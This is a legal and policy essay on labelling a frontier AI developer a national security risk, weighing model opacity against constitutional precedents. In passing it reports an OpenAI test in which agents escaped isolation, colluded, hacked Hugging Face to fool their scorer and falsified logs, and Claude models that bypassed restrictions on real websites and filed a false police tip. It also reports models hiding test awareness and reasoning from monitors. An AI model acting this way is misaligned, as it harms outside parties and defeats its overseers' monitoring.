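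Partial methods are doing better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation, a list of numbers from inside the model, into a description in ordinary language. The second tries to rebuild those numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the rebuilt numbers as close as possible to the originals, which should happen only if the description carries information about them. Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

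The method has two limits that matter to a buyer. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so a fluent description can be wrong, and the researchers had to check their findings in other ways. The method also requires the model's activations, which a customer who only sends prompts never sees. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its live systems, but Lindsey wrote that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

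An older method of testing models, reading what they write, may be getting less reliable. Testers rely heavily on this text, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out while working on a problem. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

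Testing before deployment is therefore useful but incomplete. If the Department of War gives Claude a thousand old intelligence files and compares its summaries with those of human analysts, it will learn a lot about ordinary mistakes but less about whether the model can detect tests and behaves differently in real use. The Department gave Judge Lin no evidence that its tests could miss a hidden flaw. It could have cited the developers' own research, but much of that research would have counted equally against Anthropic's competitors.

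### The black box at oral argument

At the D.C. Circuit's May 19 hearing, the judges pressed both sides on whether Claude's opacity justified the designation and whether the Department had less intrusive ways to end the relationship, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Rao said, according to Bloomberg. Judge Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable." Judge Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

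Katsas's worry would hold even if everyone at the company that trained the model were loyal and careful, because an unpredictable model could still give a commander bad advice. But every large language model carries this risk, including whichever one replaces Claude. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. That concession concerned a different statute but the same technology.

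The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued more narrowly that Claude might contain "red line" restrictions "that the government isn't aware of." Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission, but the version the military approved could already contain a hidden restriction. A stronger reply would have been that the Department can test for refusals, which are easier to detect than most flaws because the user sees them.

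### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools and act with little supervision) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers to their test, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code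 on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The attack peaked from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that it already had. OpenAI then realized that both companies were dealing with the same incident, according to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21 and published its technical report 36 days later, on August 26.

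Most of the initial delay came from OpenAI not knowing about the attack. It told the public within a day or so of finding out. A duty to report incidents promptly would therefore have saved very little time, but a duty to monitor internal tests might have prevented the attack. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running it on this test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had other warnings when agents gained administrator access to an internal software store on June 26 and caused an outage through heavy use of it on July 4. It investigated, paused some tests and approved a restart on July 7.

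Opacity still mattered to the investigation. The agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not rule out that it had missed more skillful attempts. But OpenAI could have caught the break-in with tools it already had.

METR's investigation shows how much outsiders depend on a company's cooperation. OpenAI chose the dates METR would cover and could redact any nonpublic information. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it planned to fix them. METR's team spent six days at the company and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, but it could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR praised OpenAI's openness and wrote that, apart from the redactions noted in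 the report, the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admitted that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected "judgment calls" during editing. The Decoder reports that, for a thorough investigation, METR wants to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

OpenAI never intended to sell the research model, so a customer could have tested OpenAI's products thoroughly without learning anything about the model. CyberScoop reports that the company will now apply its own safety benchmarks to unreleased models and alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.

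### Claude's actions on real websites

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. According to the report, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

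In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, Fortune, October 2026).

A company also has an interest in how outsiders interpret such events. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a charge by the critic Nathan Calvin about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. Calvin says the letter described incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. The explanation may have been partly right, but members of Congress could hardly check it without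 the transcripts.

### How much developers disclose

Two incidents cannot show how open the industry is as a whole. The best-known broad measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, which scores developers on 100 indicators of what they publish. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their models after release.

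These scores are a year old and predate the 2026 incidents. The index also measures what a company publishes, not how safe its models are or what it tells a government customer in private. Anthropic gave the Department a good deal of information that the public never saw. Still, companies differ much more in how much they disclose than in how well they understand their models. Secrecy could therefore be a reason to treat one supplier differently, but model opacity could not. Anthropic's middling score gives no reason to single it out.

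### Rules for every developer

If nobody can fully explain any frontier model, the government has a good reason to require testing of all of them, especially before they do dangerous work. It could also require developers to give auditors access to activations, or require a person to check a model's advice before anyone acts on it. These measures reduce the harm a model can do even if nobody can explain it.

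Company secrecy calls for different duties. The law could require developers to monitor their internal tests, report serious incidents by a deadline, and keep the models and transcripts involved for investigators. Keeping them would have helped METR, which could not question the main model in the incident it was investigating. These duties would need to cover models that a company never sells, which is hard to do through a purchasing contract. Some states already require incident reports by statute.

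Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI withheld details of how it trained the research model, and a full public account of an attack can help others repeat it. Confidential reports to an agency would address much of this concern, though the public would then have to rely on the agency.

There is a strong case for applying such duties to developers generally, because the problems are widespread. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A rule that covered only OpenAI because its incident became famous would miss the others.

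### Opacity as a reason to exclude one supplier

The government can accept all this and still argue that opacity makes trust in the supplier decisive. A buyer that can fully check a product has little need to trust the supplier. If it can't, the supplier's honesty matters a great deal, even when competing products are just as hard to check. The Department could therefore accept an opaque model from a company it trusted and reject an equally opaque one from a company it did not.

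A rough calculation shows why this is a good argument. The chance of receiving a model with undetected sabotage is the chance that the supplier sabotages it multiplied by the chance that tests miss the sabotage. If tests miss half of all sabotage, a supplier with a 1 in 10 chance of planting it would get it past the tests 1 time in 20, and a supplier with a 1 in 10,000 chance would do so 1 time in 20,000. If the tests caught everything, both risks would be zero and it would hardly matter which supplier the Department trusted.

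But the government then has to show that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to plant something, and opacity is not evidence of that. Good evidence might be that a company had lied to the Department's testers, refused an inspection that its competitors accepted, or hidden an incident involving a government system. The two-month delay over the Philadelphia tip at least raises a question of this kind. The delay came months after the March designation, though, so it could not have been a reason for the designation. OpenAI also had a far more serious incident the same summer.

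The Department had much less than this in March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Department had identified no potential supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026, the date of Michael's memorandum. By summary judgment, the government still relied on only one factor unique to Anthropic, "trust," which it said the company had lost through its hostility in the press and its criticism of the Department's views on AI. Public criticism is weak evidence of secret sabotage, and excluding a company because of it also raises a free speech problem.

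The government could answer that officials need not wait for proof when a hidden flaw might kill people, and that judges are poorly placed to decide whom the military should trust. That is right for an ordinary purchase, where a buyer may drop a supplier on suspicion alone. But a supply chain risk designation is an official finding of danger. Every frontier developer's models are opaque, so if opacity and a distrust that no court may examine were enough for a designation, the government could exclude any developer whenever it liked.

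The government can also respond to limited transparency with measures short of exclusion. The Department could have tested Claude more heavily, asked for access to its activations, or kept it off the most sensitive systems during an audit. Lin found nothing in the administrative record (the documents on which the Department based its decision) about what less intrusive measures the Department had considered.

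## Have other industries received weaker constitutional protection because of what they do?

Privileged access and opacity may give the government reasons to regulate frontier developers. They could also weaken a developer's constitutional rights, but only if courts let a company's line of business affect its rights. Courts have sometimes done so, giving radio stations less freedom of speech than newspapers and letting the police inspect junkyards without a warrant. The government has sought similar treatment for the internet and encryption software, with much less success.

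### Broadcasting and the internet

In November 1964, a Pennsylvania radio station aired a program in which the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, the author of a hostile book about Senator Barry Goldwater. Cook demanded free airtime to reply, and the station refused. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, ordered the station to give him the airtime. It based the order on the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover public issues and treat each side fairly.

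The station argued that the First Amendment let it decide what to broadcast. It lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), mainly because two nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so somebody has to decide who may broadcast. The Court reasoned that if 100 people want licenses and there are only 10 frequencies, most of them must stay off the air, and the government may require those who get licenses to share their frequencies.

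A government lawyer defending special rules for AI would quote the Court's statement that "differences in the characteristics of new media justify differences" in First Amendment standards. The Court still applied the First Amendment to broadcasting. It noted that Congress had forbidden the FCC to censor programs, and it said it would reconsider if the fairness doctrine made stations avoid controversial subjects.

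Newspapers received stronger protection than broadcasters. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in print. An encyclopedia entry on *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* compares the two cases and concludes that electronic media had less editorial freedom than print, though technology later undercut the scarcity argument. The Court ruled for the newspaper even though Florida's side had made an economic scarcity argument, that so few companies owned newspapers that hardly anyone could start a competitor.

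AI resembles newspapers in this respect. Few companies can train a frontier model because chips, electricity and skilled staff cost so much. But one company's training run does not interfere with another's, and companies could train models without the government licensing them to do so.

In 1996 Congress made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send children indecent material online or display it where they could see it. The government defended the law partly by citing the broadcasting cases. In *Reno v. ACLU*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1997) identified three grounds for treating broadcasters differently: a long history of government regulation, scarce frequencies, and the way programs enter people's homes uninvited. It found that none applied to the internet, where capacity was inexpensive and users had to look for material. It held that the broadcasting cases "provide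 no basis for qualifying the level of First Amendment scrutiny" for the internet.

A chatbot looks much more like the internet of 1997 than like radio, because the user opens it and types a question. AI may sometimes be intrusive, since companies now put AI-written answers into search results and office software whether or not the user asked for them. Even so, AI has neither the scarce frequencies nor the decades of licensing that supported the decision in *Red Lion*.

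### Inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment exception for "closely regulated" businesses is a better precedent for the government, because it depends partly on the danger a business poses. On November 17, 1982, police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and the "police book" in which New York law required him to list the vehicles he handled. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from vehicles and parts in the yard, found that some were stolen, and arrested him.

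They had no warrant, but a state statute allowed such inspections. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), the justices upheld the search. A person who enters a closely regulated trade, they reasoned, knows that inspectors will come and so has a weaker claim to privacy at work. An inspection without a warrant is then reasonable if it meets three conditions:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the trade.
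- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute does the job of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and by limiting the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this exception for closely regulated industries in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance let the police demand to see a hotel's guest register at any time and arrest an owner who refused. The justices struck it down by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. The majority noted that in 45 years the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It said hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous," even though criminals can use them, as they can almost any business.

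Little wrote in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, his analysis of the ruling, that the Court appeared to restrict its earlier doctrine. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the doctrine had never depended on danger. He focused on what people entering a trade should expect, and listed businesses that lower courts had added to the exception, including pharmacies, nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers. State constitutions can also give businesses more protection. Five years after *New York v. Burger*, New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution.

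Under *Patel*, the government could make a decent case that frontier AI is dangerous in the sense the ruling requires. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence of this than customers using a model for fraud. The break-in began in an internal test with no customer involved, which is more like an accident at a mine. Customer fraud would not be enough, since it resembles criminals using a hotel. The industry's novelty would not defeat the government's case. In *Burger*, the Supreme Court repeated its earlier warning that a test based only on the length of regulation would be absurd, because it would rule out warrantless inspections of new and hazardous industries like nuclear power.

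The government's difficulty is that frontier AI has no comprehensive inspection scheme. A New York vehicle dismantler needed a license, had to keep the police book and show it on request, and faced criminal penalties for breaking the rules. The statute stated plainly that officers could examine his stock. SB 53 requires a developer to adopt a safety framework and report incidents, but these duties do not give comparable notice of inspections. A legislature could give that notice by licensing frontier developers and establishing an inspection program, but an agency could not create the exception just by announcing that AI is dangerous.

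If a legislature passed such a law, it would surely have a substantial interest in preventing the theft of model weights or an escape like the one at OpenAI. Whether officials needed to inspect without a warrant would depend on what they wanted to examine.

An inspector who arrives unannounced at a developer's premises can see whether guards check badges and whether an unauthorized employee can reach the machines that hold the model weights. With a week's warning, the company could fix any lapses before the visit. The Supreme Court accepted the same reasoning for unannounced inspections of mines, because operators could temporarily fix hazards if warned.

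Los Angeles argued that hotels would falsify their registers if they had time to object to an inspection. The Supreme Court answered that the police could get a warrant without telling the hotel, or guard the register until a hearing. An agency could likewise order a developer to preserve its logs while a judge considered any objection. METR found falsification in the OpenAI agents' records, but it happened before any investigator arrived, so a surprise visit would not have undone it. Logs may also contain prompts from customers, who may have their own privacy rights in them and did not choose to enter a closely regulated industry.

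Raiding a developer to seize a model would achieve very little, because testing a frontier model takes days, a lot of computing power and usually help from the company's staff. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, METR could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Investigators would get more from an order requiring the developer to keep a model available and let them run it. The developer could contest that order in court first without defeating its purpose. If investigators feared that a company would substitute a better-behaved model, they could require it to record a cryptographic hash of the model's weights in advance. A hash is a short code computed from the weights, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered them.

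The statute would also have to control whom the inspectors visited and how often. The mining law the Court approved required inspections at least four times a year at some mines, whereas the Los Angeles ordinance let the police search one hotel ten times a day and ignore the one next door. A law that sent inspectors twice a year to every developer above a computing threshold could meet this third condition, which exists to prevent officials from using their discretion to single out a company they had just argued with.

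Most investigations of AI developers would not need the exception. *Patel* lets agencies use administrative subpoenas, as long as the business can object before it faces a penalty. An official can issue one without probable cause, usually on a simple form. A 2002 Justice Department report counted about 335 federal powers to issue these subpoenas. A government customer can also ask for access in its contract.

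### Information that is secret from birth

Information usually becomes a government secret when an official classifies it, but the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear weapons data by default. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, along with certain data on nuclear material and energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition has no exception for private research, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone, using only published sources, could produce Restricted Data.

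In 1979, the government used this theory to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret." In *'Born Classified'*, a column written while the case was under way, Goodale (1979) explained why the theory was unusual. The government only had to show that the information met the statutory definition and that the publisher had reason to believe, as the Act required, that it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

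In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) granted a preliminary injunction against publishing Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. He thought the article might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys" at a time when only five countries had the bomb. He did not think a reader could build one in the basement, because that takes a large industrial base and a group of talented scientists. Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing it might result in nuclear war.

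This ruling applied the usual First Amendment test to nuclear information. Warren began from the heavy presumption against prior restraint, meaning an order that stops speech before publication, and found that the government had overcome it. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Those papers described events at least three years old, and the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. The "most vital difference," in his view, was that Congress had passed a specific statute against disclosing this kind of nuclear data.

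*The Progressive* is a weak precedent because it is one trial judge's preliminary order, and no appellate court decided whether he was right. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, other newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979.

Part of Warren's reasoning applies to AI. Detailed instructions for making a pathogen more lethal could meet his test whether a person or a model wrote them, and a frontier developer might have such material from its own safety testing. The Atomic Energy Act already covers an AI company that publishes hydrogen bomb designs, just as it covered a magazine. But a rule that made all frontier AI research secret from the moment it was created would be far broader. Governments produced most early knowledge of nuclear weapons in secret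 programs, while private companies and universities developed modern AI and published much of it. A definition covering "all data concerning the design of AI models" would include thousands of published papers and much of the computer science curriculum.

The injunction also left the magazine free to argue about nuclear policy. Warren thought the public could have that debate without the technical details, and he called the magazine's campaign "laudable." By the same reasoning, a court might stop Anthropic from publishing dangerous test results, but that would give the government no power over Amodei's essays on surveillance.

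### Encryption code and model weights

In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to post its source code, the version that programmers write and read, on the internet. The rules required a government license because foreigners could download the code. The government worried that people could run the software to hide messages from American intelligence agencies.

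A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote, "Cryptographers use source code to express their scientific ideas" (quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*). She held that because the code was speech, the licensing system was a prior restraint. Such a system could delay speech only for a short, specified time, and had to allow a quick appeal in which the censor had to justify the suppression. Global Freedom of Expression's summary, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), adds that the court did not regard all software as expression.

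The opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, which people often cite for the rule that code is speech, has no binding force. In September 1999, Chief Judge Hug announced that the opinion was withdrawn and that a larger panel of the court would rehear the case. The government then loosened its export rules, and the larger panel never ruled.

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a more secure precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, also wanted to post encryption code. The trial judge had held that such code was not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit disagreed and sent the case back without striking down the export rules. The government could still try to prove that national security outweighed the free exchange of code. Later courts have read the decision as applying intermediate scrutiny.

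These rulings protect some of a frontier developer's work better than the rest. A research paper, or training code that engineers write and read, is very close to Snuffle. Model weights are harder to defend as speech because nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. Fletcher stressed that Bernstein's source code was text for people to understand, unlike code that only machines read. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. So although opacity does little to justify singling out one developer, it helps the government argue that it can restrict the export or release of weights.

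Scholars disagree more sharply about what models write. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a model answers a question, nobody with speech rights is communicating the answer, because the developer neither chose it nor knew what it would be. If he is right, legislatures would be much freer to regulate what models produce. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reach the opposite conclusion in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), relying largely on users' rights to receive information and to use tools to create their own speech.

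Salib has a good point about the developer, but users' interests are a serious obstacle to his conclusion. A law against chatbots criticizing the president would restrict what millions of people could read, even if no programmer had intended any particular criticism. In any case, Salib's theory would not create an exception for frontier developers. Because it concerns outputs, it would apply equally to a small company's chatbot and would not affect statements written by Anthropic's own executives.

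### Foreign control of TikTok

The government's best precedent for singling out one technology company is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). In 2024 Congress passed a law that made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update apps controlled by a foreign adversary. The law named TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, and gave them 270 days to separate the American service from Chinese control. After that, the law would in effect ban the app, which had about 170 million U.S. users, from the country.

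All the justices voted to uphold the law. The Court assumed without deciding that a rule about who owns a company triggers First Amendment review. It then applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern that China could use its control of ByteDance to collect sensitive data on Americans did not depend on what anyone said on TikTok. Justice Sotomayor would have held outright that the First Amendment applied. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought it would survive a stricter test.

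TikTok's ownership gave the Court a reason to treat it differently from other apps. The justices acknowledged that many American companies also collect enormous amounts of personal data, but a foreign adversary could exploit TikTok's data because ByteDance was subject to Chinese laws requiring it to assist with intelligence work. They also stressed "the inherent narrowness of our holding" and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

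By that reasoning, the government could not single out an American developer for training its own models or being unable to explain them, because the same is true of all its competitors. A frontier developer controlled by a hostile government would be in a much weaker position. Such control was the deciding factor in the case, and an American developer that has merely quarreled with its own government is not subject to it.

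*TikTok* supports deference to Michael's memorandum less than the government might argue. The Court did accept a prediction about what China might do without proof that China had already done it, and the memorandum was also a prediction. But the justices were deferring to Congress, and they had a public record that included years of official concern and failed negotiations over a security agreement. They declined to use the classified evidence the government had submitted. Michael's memorandum came only after the decisions it supported.

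In *TikTok*, the government argued that China could secretly manipulate which videos Americans saw, a concern similar to its fear that Anthropic would quietly train its own views into Claude. The majority upheld the law without relying on that argument, finding that Congress would have passed it for data security alone. Gorsuch was openly skeptical of the argument, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" A military buyer can still insist on knowing what a model has been trained to do, but Gorsuch's objection would carry more weight if Congress tried to regulate the values of chatbots that the public uses.

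### How far courts have gone

No court in these cases held that a constitutional safeguard had stopped applying to a whole industry. The Court came closest in *Burger*, where it dropped the warrant requirement but still required the search to be reasonable and the statute to limit the inspectors' discretion.

| Subject | Feature the government relied on | Effect on the safeguard | Legal basis and who it covered |
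|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | Scarce frequencies | More lenient free speech review | Federal statute; every licensed station |
| Junkyards | Market for stolen vehicles, in a heavily regulated trade | No warrant, but limits on the search | State statute; every vehicle dismantler |
| Hydrogen bomb data | Risk of mass death | Usual test for prior restraints, which the judge found satisfied | Federal statute; anyone disclosing the data |
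| Encryption source code | What the software can do | Free speech protection still applied | Export regulations; anyone exporting the code |
| TikTok | Control by a foreign adversary | Intermediate scrutiny, on the assumption that the First Amendment applied | Federal statute; a named company and a wider class |

In every case the government won, a legislature had already passed a law dealing with the feature in question. In 2020, President Trump tried to ban transactions with TikTok by executive order, but federal courts blocked the bans because they went beyond what Congress had authorized. Truman had lost the steel mills because he also lacked authorization from Congress. When Congress passed its own law on TikTok four years later, the Supreme Court upheld it. But a statute is not always enough, since the government had one in *Reno* and still lost.

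A defined class also helps because it shows that officials are responding to a feature of the business rather than to a particular owner, and because it gives everyone in the trade notice of the rules. It is not essential, since Congress has named individual companies, including TikTok and, in procurement laws, Kaspersky and Huawei. But each had a foreign connection that Congress had treated as a security threat.

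When the government excluded Anthropic, it had two statutes, Section 3252 and Section 4713, that let agencies exclude risky suppliers of many kinds. But neither contains a finding by Congress that frontier AI developers should have fewer rights than other suppliers. Contractors do have somewhat weaker speech protection in their dealings with the government, but only because they are contractors, and the same rule would apply to a company that sells boots to the Army.

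The government could fairly reply that these precedents are old and AI is moving quickly, so courts may need to adapt before Congress does. The justices in *TikTok* were wary of setting rules for new technology too early, but that caution could support either side. The earlier exceptions have also weakened over time. *Red Lion* has lost much of its technical basis, *Patel* limited the reach of *Burger*, and the *Progressive* injunction lasted only months.

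An inspection law modeled on the one for mines is probably the most promising way to give frontier developers less constitutional protection than ordinary companies, because it would rest on a danger they actually pose and would apply to all of them. It would affect only their right to insist on a warrant. Federal inspectors can enter a mine without a warrant, but the owner keeps other constitutional rights, such as the right to criticize the secretary of labor, who oversees the inspections.

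## When can a domestic AI company be labelled a national security risk?

Sections 3252 and 4713 apply to information technology suppliers in general. To exclude Anthropic, the Department of War had to show that the company met the legal definition of a supply chain risk, but it did not need an argument specific to frontier AI. Neither statute exempts American companies. But Congress passed both mainly because it was worried about spies and saboteurs, and nobody had settled whether they also cover a domestic supplier that openly refuses a customer's terms.

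Lawfare and Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, say the government has rarely used the powers it applied to Anthropic, so the judges had very little precedent to follow. The closest precedent dates from September 2025, when the director of national intelligence issued the first published exclusion order under the 2018 act. It barred Acronis AG, a Swiss maker of backup and security software, from intelligence agencies' contracts and from systems that hold some of the most sensitive classified information. The order relied not on Section 4713 but on a neighboring provision of the act, which works through an interagency council. Acronis was also foreign, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that the government had never before publicly designated an American company.

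### The two definitions

Section 3252 is the older statute. In 2010 a Senate committee worried that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had exposed the Department to attacks through its suppliers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the committee's report described a growing risk from "counterfeit or malicious code" and other defects that suppliers might introduce. The Department's 2012 instructions referred to sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements."

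In 2018 Congress gave a similar power to agencies across the government. It reused most of the earlier definition but changed several important words.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the power | The Department of War | The head of any executive agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
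| The effect on the product or system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function, use or operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function, use or operation |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | A wider range of information technology |

These changes can produce opposite results on the same facts. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some requests, and these refusals have interrupted government work. Under Section 3252, a court has to ask whether this makes the company an adversary that might subvert a military system, and in ordinary English it does not. Under Section 4713, Anthropic is a person, its training shapes the design of the model, and a refusal denies a user something. If "manipulate" means to control something skillfully, Anthropic's conduct fits the definition. The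 D.C. Circuit majority could therefore accept Judge Lin's reading of the older statute and still rule for the government.

Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic also met the older definition. He wrote that the company was seeking "an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and that this made it a supply chain risk under Section 3252. Lin replied that the statute is aimed at covert acts or hacks, not at a position a company takes openly in a contract negotiation.

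Lin left open the possibility that an American company could be an adversary. A domestic supplier that planned to plant malicious code would presumably qualify, but she found no reason to expect this of Anthropic. The Department had inferred from the company's public statements and one executive's question about a military operation that Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin thought sabotage would be surprising after months of "cordial" negotiations. She also noted that the statute allows a designation only when it is "necessary to protect national security," a limit that would mean little if the secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant or difficult to trust.

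### Does manipulation require a bad motive?

In Washington, Anthropic argued that Section 4713 also requires ill intent. The majority disagreed. According to CCIA, the majority read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow." It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

There are good arguments for this reading. Congress replaced "subvert," which sounds hostile, with the more neutral "manipulate." It also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and the word would add little if every verb already implied malice. A supplier can extract data openly, as many software companies do under their terms of service. Motive may also matter little to the user, since a commander whose software refuses an urgent task has the same problem whether or not the supplier meant well.

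Judge Henderson, dissenting, reached the opposite conclusion based on the words around "manipulate" and the law's history. In her view, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." She used an approach courts often take when a general phrase follows a list of specific examples, which is to read the phrase as covering only things of the same kind. The Supreme Court did so in *Fischer v. United States* (2024), a case about the January 6 riot at the Capitol. A criminal statute punished anyone who destroyed records or "otherwise" obstructed an official proceeding, and the Court used the narrow first part to limit the broad second part. Read the same way, "otherwise manipulate" would cover only tampering that resembles sabotage.

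The change from "adversary" to "any person" is easy to explain on her reading. A foreign government can bribe an American engineer or break into an American company's network, and an agency should not have to prove that the company itself is an enemy. The change makes the law cover more people, but not necessarily more kinds of conduct.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words in the legislative history pointed to different threats. Judges now give legislative history less weight than they once did. Frazier quotes Justice Elena Kagan's comparison of citing it to "putting extra icing on a cake already frosted," but adds that justices with differing views have recently been willing to look beyond the text.

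Henderson has the better reading, though the case is close. The main problem with the majority's definition is its breadth. Every software company skillfully arranges the design of its product, and nearly every product is built not to do certain things. A program that stops working when the subscription expires would qualify. Other parts of the statute would still limit the government, particularly the need to show that an exclusion is necessary for national security, but the definition itself would add almost no limit. Henderson's reading still does not explain the switch from "subvert" to "manipulate" very well.

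Henderson's reading would also let the government act against the hidden restrictions its lawyer warned about at the May hearing. If a developer secretly trained its model to refuse lawful orders and told the Department that it had not, that would be deceptive in the way she described. The government would need some evidence that the developer was likely to do this.

### Less intrusive measures

The different definitions cannot explain the whole conflict between the courts. Both statutes require, in identical words, a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" to reduce the risk. The government lost on this point in California but still won in Washington.

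Lin concluded that Hegseth had stated the required finding without actually making it. He had only repeated the statutory phrase, and Michael later declared that the Department had considered other options, without naming any. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to give congressional committees a discussion of the measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that contained no such discussion.

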